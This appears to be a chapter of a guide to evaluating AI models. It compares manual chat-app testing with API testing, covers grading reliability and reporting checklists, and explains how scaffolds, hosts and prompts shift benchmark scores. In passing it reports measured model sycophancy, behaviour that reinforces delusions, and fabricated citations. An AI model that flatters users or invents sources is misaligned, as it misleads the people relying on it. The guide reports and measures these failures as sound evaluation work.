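1. Write down the claim, the exact prompt and the grading rule before asking any real test questions. Try them on practice questions that are not in the test. The rule should cover a correct answer in the wrong format, two conflicting answers, a refusal and no reply. It should also set the number of retries and allow them only when there is no answer.

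2. Prepare the account. Some apps save details from earlier conversations and add them to new ones, so turn this memory off and clear any personal instructions. Turn off the use of conversations for training, especially if the questions are private. Decide whether to allow web search. If the claim is about what an ordinary user gets, a new account with the default settings may be the better choice, but the tester still has to write the settings down.

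3. Start a new conversation for every question. Otherwise the model receives the earlier questions and answers along with the new one, and a mistake in question 3 can affect question 4. Paste the prompt from a file, because retyping introduces small differences.

4. Check the model and mode each time. In ChatGPT, stop at a thinking limit and continue the next day, in case the app changes models. Photograph or capture the screen while the mode is visible.

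5. Save the whole reply as text, including a wrong or incomplete one. With it, record the question's identifier, the date and time, the app, the type of account, the menu setting, the tools that were on and the number of attempts. Copied mathematics and code often come out damaged, so compare the text with the screen before closing the conversation.

6. If the test compares several models, ask each of them the same question before moving on to the next one. A tester who finishes one model in the first week and starts another in the second can't separate a difference between the models from a change to one of the apps.

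7. Remove the model names, shuffle the replies and have two people grade them separately. Keep both sets of marks, report how often they agreed and explain how the graders settled the rest.

A tester with 30 questions and one afternoon may not manage all seven. The prompt, the grading rule and the full replies matter most, because nobody can repair the other omissions later without them. For example, another grader can read the replies months later only if the tester saved them.

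### Grading by people

The last step, grading, takes more work for some questions than for others. Two people will rarely disagree about whether a reply gives the integer 114, but a proof or a business plan is much harder to grade.

A model can also reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. In a separate part of the Deep Think study, Epoch AI asked a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad ten times. The model gave the correct number in four attempts, but its reasoning was completely incorrect each time. It would have scored 40 per cent if only the number were checked, but zero if a person graded the proofs. The grading rule therefore has to specify whether the test measures the final answer or the reasoning.

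*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 77 research-level maths problems. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the proofs from 0 to 3. The replies are labelled Answer A, Answer B and so on, in an order shuffled separately for each grader. Graders see the models' names only after they have graded all the replies to that problem. They also keep notes on their decisions so that they grade every reply the same way.

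To find out how reliable the grades were, several people graded the same replies to 43 of the problems. In 144 comparisons between pairs of graders, they gave exactly the same grade 56.2 per cent of the time and were within one point 89.6 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random among four grades would be within one point 62.5 per cent of the time, so the second figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

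The graders agreed much more about whether the end result was correct (93.7 per cent) than about whether the logic was wrong (66.7 per cent). Some disagreement came from a lack of specialist knowledge. A second grader sometimes marked a proof wrong because they did not know that a theorem the model cited existed. The problem's author is probably the better judge in such cases, and averaging the two grades would make the result worse.

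Raw agreement can mislead on right-or-wrong marks too, especially when most answers are wrong. Suppose two graders each accept 15 of 100 answers and give the same mark to 90 of them. If they had handed out their marks at random, they would have disagreed on about 25.5 answers, because

2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255

The graders actually disagreed on 10, so Krippendorff's alpha, which Inspect also uses for its judges, is 1 − 10 / 25.5, or about 0.61. That is only moderate agreement, and the graders should probably clarify their rule before anyone relies on the score.

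A grader who reads a fluent answer first may write criteria that happen to fit it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) prevents this by revealing the material in stages. The grader first checks the question and the reference solution, then writes at least three criteria, and only then sees the model's answer. The automatic score stays hidden until the grader has finished marking. Grading in stages takes longer, but it suits questions with no single correct answer.

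### Collecting by hand and scoring with a harness

When the answers are short, people can do the typing and leave the marking to software. Epoch AI did this with Deep Think's Python functions. A tester can do the same in Inspect with a small solver that reads a saved reply from a file instead of calling a model:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from inspect_ai.model import ModelOutput
from inspect_ai.solver import solver

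@solver
def saved_reply(folder):
    async def solve(state, generate):
        path = Path(folder) / f"{state.sample_id}.txt"
        text = path.read_text(encoding="utf-8")
        state.output = ModelOutput.from_content("chat-app", text)
        return state
    return solve
```

In the four-question quiz, saved_reply("replies") would replace the two solvers, and the number of epochs would be 1. The tester would save the reply to the first question as 1.txt, the reply to the second as 2.txt, and so on. The scorer then marks these replies by the same rule as replies from an API. Inspect still requires a model name on the command line, but the tester can use its dummy model, mockllm/model, because this solver never calls a model. The tester should record the real app and mode in the log's metadata, since the log will otherwise show only the dummy model.

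UK AISI's *Custom Agents* describes a custom agent as a function that receives and returns the conversation and the latest output, so it could also supply a saved reply. A programmer could instead add the collection of files to Inspect as a new type of model. For a single test, the short solver is usually enough.

Inspect also lets a tester load the replies first and score them later. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that the option `--no-score` produces a log without scores, and that `inspect score` adds them afterwards. If the tester applies a second scorer, Inspect by default keeps the old scores and adds the new ones. This would suit Epoch AI's decision about the 19 malformed answers, because one scorer could apply the strict rule and another the lenient one.

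Sometimes a person has to change an individual mark. The function edit_score(), described in UK AISI's *Log Files*, records the new mark, who changed it and why. It also keeps the original mark in the history and recalculates the overall score. The change affects only the copy in memory until the tester writes the log back to disk. If the nine accepted answers had been in an Inspect log, each could have had its own short explanation, and a critic could have reversed any of them.

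Saved text files are simpler to use than Inspect's human agent and contain more of the evidence. The human agent puts a person in the model's place, with the same task, sandbox and scorer, and the person submits an answer by typing a command. According to UK AISI's *Human Agent*, it is meant to measure how well people do on tasks for agents. A tester could copy the question into a chat app and submit the app's answer, but this works only for short answers and needs a Linux sandbox that a quiz would not otherwise require. The recording would show the tester typing the answer, but not the conversation that produced it.

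Automatic scoring can't detect every clerical mistake. If a tester saves the reply to question 17 as 18.txt, the scorer will compare it with the wrong target and probably mark a correct answer wrong. If the prompt is saved in the same file as the reply, a few more lines of code can catch this by checking that the prompt matches the question before passing on the reply. The dataset should also give every question a fixed identifier, because Inspect otherwise numbers the questions in order, and the numbers may no longer match the files if somebody rearranges the list.

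## What does testing by hand gain and lose?

Epoch AI's manual run of GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4 allows a direct comparison, because the model soon had an API and Epoch AI could repeat the test on its usual scaffold. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each run and eight in total, so the two runs had only four solved problems in common:

| | Solved through the API | Not solved through the API |
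|---|---|---|
| Solved in the app | 4 | 2 |
| Not solved in the app | 2 | 40 |

The paired difference between the two scores is zero. Its standard error depends on the four disagreements:

√((4 / 48 − 0²) / 48) ≈ 0.042

The margin is therefore about 8 percentage points, or four problems, either way. That is wide for a model that solves six, and the formula is only approximate with so few disagreements.

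The result shows that the app probably didn't severely impair the model. For example, if the app had cut off the model's reasoning after a minute, the manual run would probably have produced hardly any correct answers. But the result can't show that the two routes are equivalent, because the app could raise or lower the expected score by several problems and still produce this table. The runs also differed in their prompts, tools and grading, and one difference may have helped the model while another hurt it.

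The four disagreements also don't show that the app and the API are good at different problems, because a model that solves hard problems only some of the time will solve a slightly different set on every run. To separate chance from the effect of using the app or the API, a tester has to repeat the test on both.

### Seven chat systems and their APIs

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both their apps and APIs. Between March and May 2026, they sent each of 1,458 prompts five times to each app and five times to the closest matching API. The apps alone received about 51,000 prompts, so the researchers used software to operate the websites. The software sent each prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so an update between the two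 was unlikely.

The API scores were 3.4 points higher on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the app, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The gap varied much more between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | API (%) | App (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 94.4 | 93.5 |
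| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 |
| WinoGrande | Ambiguous sentences | 93.8 | 88.5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| AA-Omniscience | Specialist facts | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| AITA | Sycophancy | 79.1 | 67.2 |

The last row, AITA, accounts for much of the average gap. The mean gap over the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points. AITA uses posts from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post has a second version in which the poster is in the wrong, and a model fails if it takes the poster's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 72.6 per cent of the pairs through the API but only 44.2 per cent in the app. An error of that size could reverse a conclusion about how the product treats its users.

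The individual results don't support subtracting three points from every API score to estimate the app score, because the gap varies by model and test. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the app than through the API on WinoGrande, but less than one point lower on HellaSwag. GPT 5.3 Instant did better in the app on the bias test, scoring 93.9 per cent against 91.5 through the API.

The order of the systems changed too. Wang and colleagues ranked them on each benchmark by both routes and calculated Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where the systems' scores were far apart, but 0.11 on MMLU, where they were within a few points of each other. Some of this reordering would probably also occur between two API runs, because small random changes can reorder close scores.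 Still, a one-point lead on an API leaderboard is weak evidence for choosing one chat app over another.

The apps were also less consistent. Two API runs gave the same mark on a question 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent for two app runs. Testing an app therefore takes more repeats for the same precision, and each repeat takes more work. Epoch AI's comparison was much too small to detect a gap like the one in this study. If the app and API disagreed as often as they did for GPT-5 Pro, running each problem once on both would take about 280 problems to reduce the margin of error to 3.4 points.

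The apps may not account for the whole gap. The researchers matched each app to an API by the model's name and public documentation, so the underlying networks may have differed. They also used paid accounts, switched off the apps' tools where they could and told Gemini not to search the web, so someone with a free account and the default settings might see a larger or smaller gap. The paper's main text says that every question had a new chat, but an appendix says that later questions in the bias test arrived with conversation history. In a smaller rerun with fresh chats, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1 per cent instead of 84.0, so the history probably made little difference there.

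Wang and colleagues also say that moving from the API to the app can lower scores as much as going back a model version. This comparison is less striking than it sounds. Scores for GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off differed by an average of 4.5 points in either direction, and GPT 5.4, the newer model, scored 1.3 points lower overall.

Two other studies suggest that the difference can go either way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured eight behaviours that might reinforce or curb a user's delusions. On average, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of the harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat app, and the app version referred users to help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was much smaller, and the app did worse. These are older models, but the reversal between them is a good reason not to apply one model's correction to a new model.

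*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini displayed when people asked what to buy. Gemini's answers drew on 661 different websites through the API and 376 in the app. About 70 per cent of its API answers combined three or more types of source, compared with 19 per cent in the app. ChatGPT's totals were closer, at 411 websites through the API and 470 in the app. Researchers studying which shops or reviewers benefit from AI recommendations would therefore have to collect data from the app.

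### What testers lose

With an app, a tester often can't tell why a score has changed. If the score falls between October and November, the cause could be a new model, a new system prompt or a change to the search tool. The tester has to use whatever combination the app provides, whereas an API often lets them change one of these at a time.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the app through the API for five of the systems by adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden system prompts. The API's answers became about as inconsistent as the app's, but the accuracy gap remained. The paper reports that the average gap went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The scores in its appendix give smaller gaps, 3.8 points without the system prompt and 4.2 with it, but they also show that the prompt didn't close the gap. On HellaSwag, adding the prompt reduced GPT 5.3 Instant's API score from 88 to 63 per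 cent, far below the 91 per cent it reached in the app. The circulated text may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing the temperature had no clear effect on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight cases.

Manual studies also take so long that a product may be updated before the results are published. When the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the free version of ChatGPT in May and June 2025, the default model was GPT-4o. According to the EBU, the default had changed to a basic version of GPT-5 by 16 October, five days before the study came out. The ChatGPT results can still be useful, but a reader who opened ChatGPT the week of publication to check an answer would have been testing a different model.

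The lack of repeats is probably the most serious loss. Epoch AI's single pass over the 350 FrontierMath problems with Deep Think took several days. Running 16 epochs would have meant 5,600 entries. At five minutes each to paste, save and check, they would have taken one person about 467 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of full-time work. A manual tester therefore usually has one answer per question and can't tell a reliable success from a lucky one.

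Copying can introduce errors when text leaves the app, as it did with Deep Think's code, and also when a prompt goes in. Wang and colleagues found that one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the model no longer received the question as ordinary text. A tester who pastes prompts from a file can catch this by checking the message before sending it. The software that extracted replies from the saved pages had to remove items such as model labels and duplicated text before marking. A person copying a long reply in a hurry can include the same extra text or miss the last line.

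Finally, an app usually gives no token counts and no complete log. Without them, the tester can't tell whether a poor answer came after a long attempt or a short one, or compare two models at equal cost. With web search, the tester can save the links in the answer but may never learn which pages the model found and left out. The ChatGPT API can return both the pages the search found and those the answer cited, and *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* compared the two. The study couldn't make the same comparison for Gemini, so an API doesn't guarantee a full record either.

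### What testers gain

The most obvious gain from testing by hand is that it tests the product people use. If an app's search tool finds an outdated article and the model repeats it, the user gets a wrong answer, however well the model scores on a benchmark. An API test without search would miss this mistake, and one with a different search tool might find a mistake that the app's users never see.

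People testing by hand can also ask follow-up questions. For its study of Deep Think, Epoch AI commissioned two mathematicians to use the model in whatever way they thought informative and to comment on the results. Paata Ivanisvili took eight hard problems from his own research and often had long exchanges with the model. In six of the eight cases, it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. Once it falsely attributed a counterexample to two of his collaborators, an error he could easily recognise. He also found the model good at identifying the real obstacle in an argument, and in one case it correctly located the difficulty in a problem that mathematicians had only recently solved.

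Dan Romik asked Deep Think to look for errors in a graduate textbook he had written. Many of the errors it reported weren't real, apparently because it misread the PDF, but it did find a logical error in the commentary on a proof. It also solved an exercise by drawing a diagram that he thought showed an understanding of the geometry. Unlike Ivanisvili, he found its citations accurate in the two cases that Epoch AI describes, and one led him to a recent paper he hadn't known about.

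Deep Think's FrontierMath score wouldn't show any of this. A mathematician deciding whether to use the model might learn more from the false citations than from the score. But the two experts asked different questions and disagreed about citations, so their comments don't give an error rate. The comments are most useful for finding problems worth counting, which a tester could then do by asking for references on 100 topics and checking every one.

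Expert sessions include a person who reacts to the answers, which most benchmarks leave out. Chang, Anderson and Hofman studied this in *ChatBench* by having users answer 396 MMLU questions through conversation with a model. They collected 7,336 conversations with two models. A model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict the accuracy of people working with it. People may leave out part of a question or misunderstand a correct reply. Pasting an exam question into a chat app is therefore still an artificial test, even though the app is real. To find out whether an assistant helps people, researchers have to include people in the study.

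### Four assistants and the news

Broadcasters tested the apps because they wanted to know what the public hears about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The BBC, which had published a smaller study in February 2025, led the project with the EBU.

The organisers chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They did not try to pick difficult ones. Staff entered each question into a new chat in the free version of each assistant, with its default settings, and saved the text and the source links. With 23 sets of evaluations (the Finnish broadcaster did one in Finnish and one in Swedish), that made

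30 × 4 × 23 = 2,760 possible answers

After refusals, failed attempts and staff absences, 2,709 answers remained. The 271 journalists who graded them didn't see the assistants' names. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy, for example, counted as a "significant" issue if it could materially mislead a reader.

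According to the EBU, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common trouble, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers. The last column below comes from the counts in the report's appendix:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
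| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst result in the first column but the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracy. Its poor result came mainly from sourcing, a category that also included answers with no direct sources. That is a serious fault in a news service because readers can't check such answers. But a headline such as "76 per cent of Gemini's answers had significant issues" could easily mislead readers into thinking that 76 per cent were false.

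The study is close to ordinary use except in two ways. The questions began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few members of the public would add. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their sites also lifted those blocks for the test. Both choices made sense for learning how assistants treat broadcasters' material, but they make the 45 per cent figure a less exact estimate of what an ordinary user gets.

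The grading is harder to assess. The journalists had written and video instructions with examples of each level. Local teams then checked every significant issue for evidence and correct classification, and the central team reviewed them again. The method appendix doesn't describe a similar check of all the answers marked as having no issues, so the review was probably better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. It also doesn't include a figure for how often two journalists gave the same grade, so a difference between two countries could come from stricter graders as easily as from worse answers. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they were asking regulators to act on how AI companies use their content. Hiding the assistants' names would not remove a general bias against all four.

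The large number of answers can make the study seem more precise than it is. All 2,709 answers were to the same 30 questions, and the rate of significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9 per cent on the number of World Cup host countries to 48 per cent on whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different total. But for these 30, grading differences are unlikely to fully explain a problem in nearly half the answers.

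Repeating such a study is useful even when it can't isolate the cause of a change. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in the first study to 37 per cent in the second. Both the questions and the assistant versions had changed, so the fall doesn't measure any one model's improvement. In October 2025 the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would at least shorten the delay between an update and its evaluation.

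### Reporting rules from medicine

Health researchers ran into the problems of manual testing early, because many started asking chatbots medical questions as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Within a year of its release, at least 137 studies had evaluated chatbots' health advice or medical summaries. The CHART Collaborative, an international group of researchers, clinicians, journal editors and patients, reviewed them for its *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025). Fewer than 40 per cent of the studies reported basic details such as the test date or the number of chat sessions or prompts. Most gave too little information to identify the model and the chatbot, and few published the raw prompts and replies.

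Those omissions are hard to repair. Suppose a study found that a chatbot gave the right advice about cancer screening in 80 per cent of cases but recorded neither the date nor the version. Another researcher who gets 65 per cent can't tell whether the chatbot got worse, the first study's graders were lenient or the two studies tested different products.

The collaborative drew up a list of 140 possible reporting requirements and asked 531 people to rate them. A panel of 48 then discussed the results over three meetings and agreed on 12 items with 39 parts. The resulting guideline is the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). According to the EQUATOR Network, which lists reporting guidelines for health research, six journals published it at the same time.

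Much of CHART suits any manual test. It asks researchers to report:

- the name and version of the model and the chatbot, and the route of access
- the full date of each query, with the city and country
- the exact prompts, who wrote them and how they developed
- whether each prompt had a separate chat session
- every reply
- the standard for a correct answer, the number and background of the graders, and whether they knew which chatbot they were grading
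- how the researchers chose the sample size and whether they checked that the results could be reproduced

The city and country matter because an app can offer different features in different places. When the EBU planned its study, for example, Google's AI Mode was not available outside the United States.

The checklist has no separate items for some details that matter for this purpose, such as agreement between graders and settings like memory, web search and thinking level. A tester should add these, along with the type of account. Some items may be impossible to fill in. The EBU could name the default models in ChatGPT and Gemini, but Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model, so it could only record that it had used the default. That is still better than leaving the item blank, because it shows readers that the exact model is unknown.

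CHART makes a study easier to judge, but it doesn't set a standard of quality. A study can report all 39 parts and still use a poor sample or a wrong answer key. The guideline also excludes randomised trials and studies that follow patients over time, which have their own reporting rules. Researchers would need those kinds of studies to learn whether a chatbot improves people's health.

### Letting software work the browser

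Browser automation is a compromise between typing prompts by hand and using an API. A program opens the chat website, enters the prompts and saves the replies, so the tester can test the real product without doing all the clerical work.

The software that Wang and colleagues built shows how much care this takes. A person logged in to each account by hand. For every prompt, the program opened a new conversation, selected the model again and typed the text into the box. It checked the page twice a second and waited for two separate signs that the answer was complete. Then it saved the whole page, and another program extracted the reply later. Saving the page first is sensible even for a manual tester, because if the first attempt to extract a reply goes wrong, somebody can return to the saved page without asking the model again.

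The program also needed rules for failures. If no answer appeared within 90 seconds, it refreshed the page. If an answer was still incomplete after ten minutes, it started a new chat and sent the prompt again. It kept refusals as answers and did not retry them. The ten-minute rule may have been fine for short benchmark questions, but it would not work for a system like Google's AI co-mathematician, which could work on a problem for 48 hours. With a slow reasoning model, the rule could also change the score by replacing unfinished attempts at difficult questions with quicker second ones.

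An app is slower to query than an API, even with automation. The researchers limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a provider's limit. At that pace, the 5,600 FrontierMath entries would take nearly five days without pauses, compared with 12 weeks of typing, though somebody would have to supervise the run. Each website also needed its own code, and a redesign can break that code or, worse, make it save the wrong part of the page without raising an error. Wang and colleagues themselves call such audits brittle and difficult to reproduce.

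An app's terms of use may forbid automation altogether, as OpenAI's do for ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues warn that such restrictions can apply even to research. They advise users of their code to follow the relevant terms and laws and to limit the rate of requests. An evaluator should read each app's current terms and ask for written permission where they forbid automation. Asking will alert the company to the test, so the evaluator should avoid revealing the questions or the accounts in advance. Without permission, typing in a smaller set of questions by hand is safer, even if a researcher might be able to claim legal protection.

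### Choosing a method

If the budget allows, adding a small manual sample to a large API test is more useful than running a few extra epochs, because the sample can show whether the API result is badly wrong for the product. The sample should use the same questions as the API test and be collected within the same few days.

| Question | Method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How well can a model do a task with suitable tools? | API and a harness | Report the scaffold, settings and limits |
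| Which of two models is slightly better? | API, with the same questions and repeated runs | Compare the marks question by question |
| How good is a new model that has no API? | Manual test in the app | Claim only large differences |
| What does a free user get from a chat app? | Manual test with a free account and default settings | Record the date, and grade without names |
| Does an API score hold for the app? | The same prompts by both routes, on the same days | Repeat both, and keep tools as similar as possible |
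| How does an app change over several months? | A small manual test at regular intervals, or permitted browser automation | Keep the prompts and the grading rule fixed |
| What kinds of mistakes would an expert notice? | Experts who use the app and ask follow-up questions | Count the suspected mistakes in a separate test |
| Does an assistant help people do better? | A study with users, including a group without the assistant | Measure the users' results as well as the model's answers |

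## Why do two evaluators get different scores for the same model?

Two evaluators can publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, even when both use an API, because they may choose different prompts, settings, API formats, model hosts and scoring rules. Agent tests also require a choice of scaffold. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI examined these choices and measured the effects of several. Some had little effect on the score, while others changed it by more than 10 percentage points.

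### Prompts and settings

Everyone who runs GPQA Diamond uses the same questions and answer options, and only adds a few words of instruction and chooses the sampling parameters. Even so, the four public code collections that Epoch AI compared all do this differently. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness ends its prompt with "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's simple-evals also prompts the model to think step by step and to end with a line such as "Answer: B", and it sends some models a system prompt. Groq's openbench uses nearly the same wording but leaves out the instruction to think step by step. The code for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, only prompts for a letter.

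Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated a run with the same settings. The wording could still have a small effect that this test could not detect. Epoch AI notes that prompts mattered more before models reasoned at length by default.

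The American, British and Singaporean institutes saw a much larger effect in late 2024, when they tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B together. One of the benchmarks was SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the British team gave basic instructions and got an F1 score of 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason first, refined its instructions for this benchmark, and got 82.7. All three scores are correct, but the American one is the best evidence of what the model could do with careful prompting.

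If the evaluator tunes the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, the prompt may suit those questions better than others like them. NAAIMES, as the network is now called, suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the other 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. With GPQA Diamond, that would leave only about 40 to 60 questions for the final test, and the score would have a wide margin of error.

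### The scaffold

In an agent test, the scaffold includes the prompt and sampling parameters and determines which tools the model has. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, compared scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Terminus-2 gives the model only a command line, while Codex is OpenAI's own coding agent. These are the scores in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, with all three models at their "xhigh" reasoning setting:

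| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 mini was 16 points higher than CAIS's, but 12 of those points disappeared when CAIS used OpenAI's scaffold, so most of the gap is not evidence that OpenAI exaggerated. The full GPT-5.4 gained only 4 points from the switch, which fits Epoch AI's view that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. A stronger model may be able to work around a missing tool.

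An evaluator's own scores can also stop being comparable over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026, so a model tested in March had an advantage over one tested in January. Epoch AI also uses only 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure. If a model solves 400 of the 500 and all 16 excluded problems are among its failures, its score rises from 80 to 82.6 per cent. This difference is much smaller than the effect of the scaffold, but it is enough to reorder models with close scores.

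### The API format

The API format is the structure in which a program sends a conversation to a model and receives the reply. Most model hosts accept OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, so the same code can reach many models, but the format may not support everything a model can do. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own API format and Chat Completions on tau-bench, which tests how an agent deals with a simulated customer.

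A format can have such a large effect if it loses the model's reasoning. A reasoning model may work out a plan before its first tool call. If the program doesn't send that reasoning back with the tool's result, the model has to reconstruct the plan from the visible conversation after every call. This probably explains much of MiniMax's gap, although Epoch AI gives only the gap's size. Both figures come from developers who want customers to use their own formats, so an independent replication would be useful.

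The API format should matter less on GPQA Diamond than on a long agent task, because the model gets one question and gives one answer. Epoch AI lists Chat Completions as its format for OpenAI models, with an empty system prompt and each API's default temperature. Those are reasonable settings to share across models for a science quiz, but on a long agent task they could produce a score that understates what an OpenAI model can do.

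Inspect and services such as OpenRouter add software between the evaluator and the host, and that software can also fail to pass on a setting.

### The model host

Usually only the developer and a few partners host a closed model, but more than a dozen companies may host an open one, all nominally running the same network. Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. The host affected every model's score. GLM-4.6 had the widest spread, scoring around 80 per cent through the best hosts and below 40 per cent through the worst, according to *AI benchmarks are broken*, an article on the study from The Decoder.

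Epoch AI found several kinds of faults:

- Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived, which is called rate limiting.
- Some returned empty or incomplete replies, even though the model had not reached its token limit.
- Some applied a lower token limit than they advertised, so the reply ended before the model gave its answer.
- A few replies took longer than the ten minutes that the software allowed.
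- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

The last fault is the hardest to notice because every reply looks normal. An evaluator who tried to test only the high setting would have published a score for "high effort" without having used it.

The very low scores need some care, because Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of the questions right whenever it can answer, but the host fails on half of them. The score is then

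0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40

The model is just as good at science, and another evaluator who excluded the failed requests would report 80 per cent. Epoch AI chose to count them because it was comparing hosts, which makes sense for a customer who needs an answer. It doesn't do this for its public benchmark site, where, except in extreme cases, it makes sure no errors remain before reporting a score. The figures below 40 per cent therefore don't show how far two careful evaluations of GLM-4.6 would normally differ.

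Excluding failures can also be unfair. A low token limit mostly cuts off long replies, which models tend to write for hard questions, so excluding those replies makes the score too high. Raising the limit or changing hosts is better. Epoch AI dropped some hosts from its gpt-oss test because the model needed more than 32,000 tokens and those hosts didn't allow that many.

A host can also change a model's answers without causing any errors. It may store the network's numbers with less precision to save memory (quantisation), or use an outdated chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into text for the model. Even the way a host divides the network among its chips has a small measurable effect. Epoch AI found that hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators are therefore most likely to meet such faults in the weeks after a release, when people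 most want results.

NAAIMES recommends trying a few questions first to check whether the results roughly match the developer's score or other published scores. The developer's own API is the obvious reference. But Epoch AI warns that developers' APIs often protect data less well than other hosts, so an evaluator may not want to send them questions from a private benchmark.

Epoch AI describes both the scaffold and the host as having the biggest effect on results. It measured them on different benchmarks, so we can't tell from its figures which matters more. I would check the scaffold first for a closed model on an agent task, and the host first for a new open model.

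### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran the model in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games:

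| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses use max effort and 45 when both use high. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level, and the model scored higher with it at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at max.

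OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it generated about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex use them.

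ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare providers like for like. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. That belief is about the benchmark's purpose, so OpenAI can't refute it with better engineering.

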